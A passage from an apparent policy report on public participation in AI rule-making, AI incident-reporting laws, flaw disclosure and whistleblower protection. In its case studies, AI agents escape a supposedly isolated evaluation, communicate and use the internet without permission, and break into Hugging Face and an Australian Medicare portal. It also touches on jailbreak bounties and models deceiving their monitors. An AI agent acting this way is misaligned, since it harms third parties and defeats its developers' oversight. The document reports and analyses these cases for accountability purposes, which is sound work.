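| Fraction for the smaller group | 21/102 = 0.21 | 76/102 = 0.75 |
| Score | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The first statement would be well ahead in an ordinary vote, but the second gets the higher score because each group counts equally, whatever its size. Small and colleagues intend this to protect against a tyranny of the majority.

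In effect, the protection gives both groups a veto. If 95 of the 100 people in the smaller group want a right of appeal but only 180 of the other 900 do, the statement scores about 0.19. A minority can therefore block a rule it dislikes from the list of shared principles, but it cannot add one it needs without the larger group's support.

The Polis score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 if there are two groups and about 0.33 if there are five. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) instead uses the lowest level of agreement in any group, which would be 0.80 in both cases. Its groups can also be demographic segments rather than clusters of similar voters, which matters for small communities. Twenty blind people among 1,000 participants would probably not form their own cluster, so Polis would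 give them no veto, but an organiser could give them one by defining them as a group in advance.

### What the software and the organiser decide

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each and found that the opinion groups partly reflect decisions by programmers and organisers. Reports on Polis conversations often present these groups as a discovery about the public. The software starts each new calculation from the result of the previous one, and the published data do not include those earlier steps, so Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, it differed from the reported number in 42 of 112 conversations and was higher in 33 of those. He does not claim that his numbers are more correct, only that the same votes can support different groupings.

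Taiwan has used Polis to discuss AI regulation. The organisers of the vTaiwan platform collected opinions online and used them to guide an in-person workshop. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that Polis identified five opinion groups, but the software can report at most five, so there may have been more.

Most participants vote on only some of the statements. Polis normally picks the next one at random, but with unequal odds. If two statements have ten votes each and are otherwise equal, one that all ten voters supported is 121 times as likely to be shown next as one that all ten rejected. Early passes also lower a statement's odds. People who don't use a screen reader may well pass on a statement about screen readers, and the participants who do use one may then never see it. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.

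The organiser also has considerable influence. Gelauff found that organisers wrote a median of 23 seed statements before opening a conversation, and in about half of the conversations they had to approve each new statement before others could see it. Participants never learn whether a moderator removed their statement. Their typical first visit lasted about four minutes, which is long enough to react to statements but hardly long enough to weigh the evidence on an error rate.

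Some organisers make up for this by combining methods. Austria held a climate assembly over six weekends in 2022 and ran five Polis conversations alongside it, which drew more than 5,000 people. Outsiders can also inspect much of the process, because Polis publishes its code and many organisers publish the votes. This allowed Gelauff to find the faults. He advises organisers to repeat the analysis themselves once voting ends.

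### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write rules for a language model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with "Constitutional AI", in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a list of written principles, called a constitution. Anthropic had written the existing constitution itself, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations replaced it with principles from the public and measured the effect on a model.

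A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but could not track race. The researchers also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because participants in the pilot had struggled with the task. This screening may have excluded many people, since only 58% of Americans at the time had heard of or used ChatGPT. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

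Moderators reduced the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements they considered irrelevant. For example, the researchers left out the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. But the statement was also a view about what AI companies should build, and the other participants might have wanted to vote on it.

Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers ranked the statements by the group-aware score and worked down the list until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The last statement they included scored 0.723, which with two groups means roughly 85% support in each. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". Either group could have blocked a principle, so the description is not quite right for them, but it does fit people who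 were too few to form a group.

About half the concepts in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality, and accessibility for people with disabilities. Its principles more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Voters disagreed much less than one might expect from Americans discussing technology, partly because they voted on one principle at a time, and nearly everybody can support both free speech and protection from abuse when asked about each separately. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask what the model should do when two principles conflict.

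They then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, relative score from human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

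Raters also scored how harmless the answers were, and the two models' scores differed slightly. But the paper labels the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is hard to tell which model did better.

The bias result is the most encouraging, and the comparatively large fall in disability bias fits the public's interest in accessibility. But the result comes from one benchmark and one model trained on each constitution, which is too little to show that public input generally makes models fairer. A model can also follow people's wishes about its behaviour without sharing their views. On a separate test, the model trained on the public's constitution matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this happened because it declined to give an opinion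 more often, as a public that values impartiality might want.

This research had little effect on Anthropic's products. The company reported in its March 2024 documentation for Claude 3 that it had added a principle from the research, on respect for disability rights. Other principles the public wrote, such as those on objectivity, were not used outside the experiment unless Anthropic chose to adopt them.

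### OpenAI's study and the company forums

OpenAI asked a similar question in 2025 but had people rank answers rather than write rules. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, would have taken participants hours to read. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries instead saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

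OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. If the company counted pairs of answers, as its list of limitations suggests, a random ranking would have agreed with people 50% of the time. OpenAI also points out that the model was trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

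Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company said it would adopt some in the next version of the Model Spec, and that it had deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change the document's highest-ranking rules. Nobody showed the final proposals to the participants, so nobody confirmed that the researchers had understood the participants correctly.

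Meta has used deliberative polls. Its second "Community Forum", on how chatbots should deal with users, involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. In November 2025 the lab held a joint forum on AI agents for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that 503 people from India and the United States took part, and that the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them.

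In a joint forum, no single company can quietly bury an unwelcome result. But these questions are more useful to a company planning its products than to a regulator. They concern users, and an agent can also harm someone who never chose to use it, such as the owner of a small shop that receives hundreds of false orders. It is unclear what any of the six companies changed because of the forum.

The Collective Intelligence Project runs its own international surveys, called Global Dialogues, and planned to make them permanent in 2026. Its annual review, *Democracy and AI*, states that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI institutes have used the findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. To check the organisation's account, outsiders would need to know which evaluations changed. The surveys also show why standards bodies cannot simply turn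 public answers into rules. For example, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, but presumably few of them would want a standards committee to act on that.

### Participation as cover

The sociologist Mona Sloane and her co-authors gave the best-known warning about such exercises in "Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" (2020). They describe "participation-washing", in which a company presents itself as inclusive while using people's contributions for its own ends. Some participation is work. People who label images or look for faults in a chatbot improve a product, often for little or no money, without gaining any say in it. Other participation is only consultation, which Arnstein counted as tokenism.

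For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts. Most approved of public participation but could say little about their own organisation's use of it. Where it happened, it was piecemeal and gave participants no power to decide. One employee of a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Others said their companies often invited subject experts instead of ordinary people.

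Twelve interviews are too few to show how common such behaviour is, and they took place between September 2022 and January 2023, before the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises. Both companies have since published data from participants, so outsiders can compare what people said with what the company did. This makes an unwanted answer harder to hide, though the companies still chose the question, the participants and the outcome.

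Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision. OpenAI explains that participants judged single conversations and could not see risks that arise only at scale. A person may think it harmless for a chatbot to write one tailored political message, but the company has to consider someone ordering ten million. The company is also legally responsible for what it releases. These are reasons to reject some public proposals, but they do not explain why the company alone should judge its reasons. An independent body could at least compare each rejected proposal with the company's explanation for rejecting it.

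In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that broad participation duplicates the work of existing institutions and takes so many resources that it creates injustices of its own. Parliaments already make difficult choices for everybody, and their members can lose office, whereas a panel of 1,000 people answers to no one. This is a strong argument against replacing legislation with company forums. It is weaker where a legislature has already passed the choice on to others, as the EU did when it left "acceptable" risk undefined, because the alternative to a panel is then a private committee or the seller, and voters cannot remove either.

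### Models without a definite community

Co-design works best when developers know whom a system will affect. "Participation in the Age of Foundation Models" (Harini Suresh et al., 2024) argues that general-purpose models make this difficult. The same model may help to screen job applicants in Lyon, answer patients in Nairobi and write a school play. Its developer cannot bring together everyone these uses affect, and people asked about the model in general can offer only general opinions. Practitioners told Groves and colleagues the same thing. Teams working on a specific product got clear feedback, but one high-level discussion of AI models lacked focus, and the company thought it had no useful effect.

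The Anthropic experiment avoided the problem by choosing a nation as its public. That is defensible for broad principles such as honesty, but a sample of American adults contains few people from most of the communities a model might harm. Suresh and her co-authors propose a layer between the general model and the finished product, covering a field such as health care or journalism. Patients and nurses could help decide what data and rules every medical application built on a model should use. They would be discussing something they know and would not have to start again with each product. The approach depends on model developers giving these groups enough access and on product companies accepting shared rules.

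Even developers of narrower systems rarely ask the wider public. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the advice in 56 guidance documents with the answers of 130 people who develop AI, and interviewed ten of them. Of the 29 organisations behind the guidance, 26 recommended participation partly to share power over decisions. Only 11% of the developers gave such a reason for involving people. The developers mostly wanted to understand what users and customers needed.

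| Group | Developers who said their system affects it | Developers who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |

Developers who expected their system to affect one of these groups were not measurably more likely to involve that group. The most common methods were prototype tests and usability tests, which usually happen after the company has decided the product's purpose. None of the ten interviewees described choosing that purpose with users or other affected people. An applicant, for example, may be asked whether a form is confusing but not whether software should rank applicants.

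The survey used a convenience sample, mostly from a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, so its percentages are not estimates for the whole industry. Ordinary user testing is also somewhat useful, since a confusing warning can be dangerous. But eight of the ten interviewees saw potential conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what they might learn from participants, which suggests more guidance alone will not change much.

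### From a public panel to a standard

The results of these exercises did not go into formal standards. Anthropic added a principle to its constitution, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, and the Colorado poll concerned a state law. Complying with either company's document does not create a presumption of conformity. The closest link to standards is the Collective Intelligence Project's claimed influence on government AI institutes, whose tests standards bodies may later adopt.

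ANEC or another organisation with a place in JTC 21 could hold a panel while a working group is still drafting, and present the results to that group instead of waiting for the public enquiry. The European Commission could go further by funding a panel and including the panel's question in the request for a standard. Public testing can inform standards more directly. If volunteers keep finding the same kind of failure, engineers can turn it into a repeatable test and propose it to a committee.

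A panel's answer also has to be precise enough to use. One of the public's principles in the Anthropic experiment was "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible", which could not meet the Commission's demand for objectively verifiable requirements. Organisers would need to ask about the choice that engineers cannot settle. For a standard on bias, they could show a panel two groups of people with different base rates, explain that no realistic tool can equalise every error rate, and ask which errors matter more in hiring and how large a gap between the groups is tolerable. Engineers could check the figures and explain the trade-offs, and the drafters could turn the panel's answer into a clause with a numerical limit.

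Panels in different countries might choose different limits, but a European standard needs a single limit. The drafters could set the strictest limit that most panels accept, or require each provider to consult affected people before choosing its own. The second option fits JTC 21's draft on risk management, which already lets the provider set the criteria for acceptable risk. A company might object that this goes beyond the law, because the AI Act encourages stakeholders to participate in design only through voluntary codes of conduct. The requirement would still be easy to audit, because an inspector could check whom the provider invited, what it told them, what they recommended and why it departed from their advice. The provider should also have to keep the results of every round, so that the inspector can see whether it repeated the consultation to get a different answer.

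## Reporting incidents and flaws

Engineers can turn a failure into a test only if somebody tells them about it. Volunteers and panels find some failures before release, but others are noticed later by, for example, a recruiter, a nurse or a security analyst. There are four main ways to get that knowledge to people who can act on it.

| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | What gets lost |
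|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory report | Harm or danger above a legal threshold | 24 hours to 15 days | A public authority | Little or nothing | Smaller failures and near misses |
| Public database | Usually a news story | None | Anyone | The whole entry | Failures that no journalist covered |
| Flaw disclosure | An outside tester finds a defect | Agreed with the company, often 90 days in software security | The developer | The tester's findings, if published | Flaws that testers are afraid to report |
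| Employee report | A reasonable belief in a danger or a breach of law | None | A manager or an authority | Usually nothing | What people without legal protection know |

### What companies must tell authorities

The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". The definition, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

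- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or probably did. It must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within ten if somebody died. The limit is two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

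The report goes to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. This authority must act within seven days and notify the Commission. In cases involving fundamental rights, it also informs the public bodies that protect those rights. Article 73 does not require anyone to inform the public or the people harmed.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on this duty by 2 August 2025 but published a draft that September, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page invited comments until 7 November. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that if a deployer cannot reach the provider, for example if the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* adds that companies in sectors with equivalent reporting duties, such as critical infrastructure,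 would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73. This spares companies from reporting twice but spreads incident records across several regulators.

Unlawful discrimination by hiring software would count as a serious incident, but it could easily go unnoticed. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, and an employer sees only its own applicants. The provider could compare results across employers, but its 15-day reporting period does not start until it becomes aware of the problem. Under Article 85, the applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority, but she would first have to suspect the software. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that companies and authorities may also differ in how they assess the threshold for a serious incident.

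Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The European Commission (2025) left this duty out of its draft guidance. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories' first reports: two days for disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

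California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both laws require reports of "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, that results in death or injury;
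- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is "catastrophic" if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is nearly identical. The deadlines are quite different, as the law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

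| | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems, sometimes deployers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from awareness | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the Code) | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
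| Urgent cases | 10 days for a death, 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | As in the Code | 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours for the same risk |
| Recipient | Market surveillance authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services (any suitable authority if urgent) | Office in the Department of Financial Services (any suitable authority if urgent) |
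| What the public may see | No publication clause | No publication clause | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Start | With the high-risk duties, from December 2027 | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The yearly summaries go to the governor and the legislature, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* sets 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first. Few companies train models this large. If only two of them reported incidents in a year, the office could keep the companies anonymous only by removing most of the detail that other engineers would need.

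The public can also report critical safety incidents. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), as in California, the office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

### Public databases and the press

A non-profit now runs the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 to help developers learn from one another's failures. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news story, and editors group reports about the same event under a single number. Entries cover near misses as well as harm. The database is public, so anyone can search or cite it, including standards committees and job applicants.

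The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that uses software to find incidents in news coverage around the world. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, covering matters such as what happened, what harm resulted and which system was involved. If several regulators used the same criteria, researchers could combine their reports. The Commission says it wants its reporting to align with the OECD's work.

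For now, both collections depend heavily on journalists. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may produce a dozen stories, whereas software that wrongly rejects 300 applicants may produce none, because the applicants don't know about one another. Entries might also increase only because newspapers have become more interested in AI. The databases are good evidence that a kind of failure happens, but not of how often. Regulators could help by adding anonymised versions of the mandatory reports, which would include incidents that no newspaper covered.

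### Immunity and a neutral recipient in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the reports the following year. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the FAA about urgent hazards and publish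 many of the reports in a searchable database.

Immunity gives pilots a reason to report, and they can trust the promise of confidentiality because their reports go to NASA, which has no stake in punishing pilots. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act keep reports confidential, as NASA's aviation reporting system does, but do less to help others learn from them. They produce a yearly summary rather than a searchable set of accounts, and the reports go to a public authority, where the state attorney general may see them. An exact copy of NASA's system would not work well either. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a detailed account could identify a company even without its name. Developers also should not gain immunity for a large accident by reporting it. The aviation model better suits engineers who report near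 misses, because a neutral body could combine their accounts from several companies before publishing anything.

### Flaw disclosure and legal protection for testers

A tester can often demonstrate a flaw before anyone is harmed. In software security, the tester normally tells the maker privately, allows an agreed period for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes. Researchers did this in 2023 after finding that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it output pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

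*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI lacks a dependable system for reporting incidents and flaws. Some testers tell only one company about a flaw that affects several, some post it on social media, and others stay silent because they fear losing their accounts or being sued. Companies' terms of use often forbid bypassing safeguards, which testers may need to do. Since 2022, American prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests hiring software for bias.

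The paper makes three proposals:

1. Testers use a standard form for describing a flaw and follow agreed rules of conduct.
2. Developers run disclosure programmes for many kinds of flaw, with a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish or sue testers who follow the rules.
3. A coordination centre passes each report to every company whose system may have the same flaw.

The third proposal matters because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. The centre would also have to keep the prompt away from people who would misuse it, so it would need good security and some discretion over timing.

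In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that reliably get past a model's safeguards against helping with dangerous biology or similar weapons work. These programmes paid for useful research, but the companies decided which flaws qualified and whom to invite.

The General-Purpose AI Code goes further by committing signatories not to retaliate against independent outside evaluators for their tests or findings, if the evaluators follow conditions such as leaving users' confidential data alone. A signatory may normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. But the protection covers only evaluators of systemic risk. It does not extend to every customer who finds a fault, and it would probably exclude a tester who finds discrimination in hiring software built on a signatory's model. Neither the rewards nor the Code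 creates the shared centre that the paper proposes.

### Protected reports by employees

Employees often learn of a danger long before outsiders, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing their vested shares. OpenAI then released former employees from these agreements.

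SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain staff from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's safety rules. These employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, and may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

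The chapter covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer who happens to notice strange network traffic, may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. The chapter does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. As with incident reports, the public gets an anonymised yearly summary, which the attorney general will publish starting in 2027.

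The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law. In the EU, the 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and can protect public disclosure if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. This makes it broader than SB 53, although a European employee must connect the danger to a breach of EU law.

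### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
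| 27 June | Security staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's network |
| 6 July | OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the vulnerability |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public, without knowing who had attacked it |
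| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports |

Seven days after the attack ended, Hugging Face found out who had attacked it, and its openness about the attack helped. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and OpenAI's Artifactory hostname appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Because the attack was already public, the two companies could quickly recognise that they were looking at the same event. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face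 systems, companies say*.

The larger failure came before the attack. OpenAI told JFrog about the software flaw within about a day of discovering the break-in, using a form of disclosure familiar to security engineers, but there was no equally reliable way to report the agents' behaviour. One team saw the messages in May, and responders saw them again in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand their significance in early July. OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. It now accepts that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

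A legal deadline might have made little difference. No one died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only California's clause on deception could plausibly apply. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they used "deceptive techniques" and whether this showed a higher catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot use a public-records request to find out whether OpenAI filed a report. New York's law was not yet in force, and Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the European market, not an internal research model.

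OpenAI promised a public report a few days after its first announcement, while others in the industry were pressing for details, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported. It also let in outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

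Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. The web version of their report, by Wijk and colleagues, gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the messages in May or the company's response after the attack, so the public depends on OpenAI's account for both. The outside report still gave readers an independent view of the agents' behaviour within about six weeks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigators to have deeper access, including the ability to run the models and interview staff.

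### The Medicare portal case

The second case began earlier, and news of it took much longer to reach the victim. An internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, but the agent did reach non-public files.

On 23 November 2026, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how news of the Medicare breach spread. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts the break-in at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September,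 84 days after the commonly quoted date of 18 June, or 83 days if both dates are in Australian time.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it during a routine check the next afternoon. On 14 September they began checking whether the vulnerability was real. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. The public learned of the breach later that month, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

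| Stage, in Australian time | Length |
|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 days |
| Email to first reading | About a day and a half |
| First reading to the prime minister's office | About eight days |

Counted from 12 August, New York's 72-hour limit would have brought the email forward by 26 days, and California's 15-day limit would have brought it forward by 14. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because a reporting deadline starts only when the company learns of the incident. The definitions in both laws would also probably have excluded this incident. To shorten the whole delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor what their agents do outside the company as well as report what they find.

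OpenAI found the break-in during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. By October the review was costing more than $500,000 a day, and the company had informed over 100 organisations of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Better monitoring might have caught these incidents at the time.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. The hearing met most of Bovens's criteria for an accountability forum. Members of parliament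 questioned the company and judged its conduct, and the government was considering whether anyone had broken the law.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The country's experience with data breaches suggests that the government would also have to enforce the reporting deadline. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breach notices that Services Australia sent to the privacy regulator. The agency sent 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after becoming aware of the breach.

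### Secrecy and delayed disclosure

Companies and governments have good reasons to keep some reports secret. An account of how an agent broke into a system could help criminals repeat the attack before anyone fixes the flaw. A report may contain medical records or the name of an employee who raised the alarm. A company that expects a lawsuit may write less candidly if the victim's lawyers can use the report against it. California's legislature justified the exemption in SB 53 by warning that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

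These reasons mostly concern what the public should see. They are much weaker reasons for withholding information from the victim, who has to fix the vulnerability. Services Australia could not repair its portal until it knew about the break-in, and there was little privacy to protect because no patient records were involved.

Security concerns also justify secrecy only temporarily. The Hugging Face reports appeared 44 days after the attack ended and described it in detail. By then OpenAI had worked with JFrog on patches for the vulnerabilities. OpenAI referred to another affected company only as "Organization 1", which shows that a developer can explain an attack without naming every victim.

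Lawsuits are harder to deal with because victims may need the facts to win compensation. American aviation law partly solves this by barring lawyers from using the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a damages case while still letting them use the underlying facts. An AI law could protect a developer's analysis in the same way without hiding the records of what its system did.

Regulators could combine these ideas in a schedule. A developer would warn the affected organisation within a day of finding credible evidence and send the authority a first report within 72 hours, noting what it did not yet know. A public summary would follow once the organisation had repaired the fault, or after 90 days at the latest. A developer that needed longer could ask the authority for an extension, and the authority should disclose any extension it granted. Vetted investigators could see the full records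 much earlier than the public. Early reports would sometimes be wrong, and a company might have to correct an alarm after people had already spent time responding to it.

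## Published safety documents, outside audits and penalties

Incident reports mostly stay with the authorities that receive them, but anyone can read the documents AI companies publish about how they manage risk. Publishing these documents holds a company to account only if someone can check them and penalize the company for any problems found. Under most current laws, the public cannot demand proof of what the documents say, and the few who can impose penalties do not have to.

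### What companies have to publish

Developers of the most capable models publish three main kinds of document:

- A **safety framework** sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities the company will test for, which results call for stronger safeguards, and who decides.
- A **system card** accompanies a particular model and describes its intended uses, test results and safeguards.
- A **risk report** argues how much danger the company's models pose overall, given the safeguards in place.

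Companies began writing safety documents voluntarily, but California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (signed in July 2026) make much of this practice mandatory. All three require large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to send officials their catastrophic risk assessments, according to DLA Piper (2026). Cooley (2026) explains that the Illinois law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

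The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, lists ten subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover. They include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models and risks from using a model inside the company. The developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it does not have to follow any particular standard. The work of standards committees may therefore affect a framework only as far as the developer chooses.

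A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must normally describe and justify each removal.

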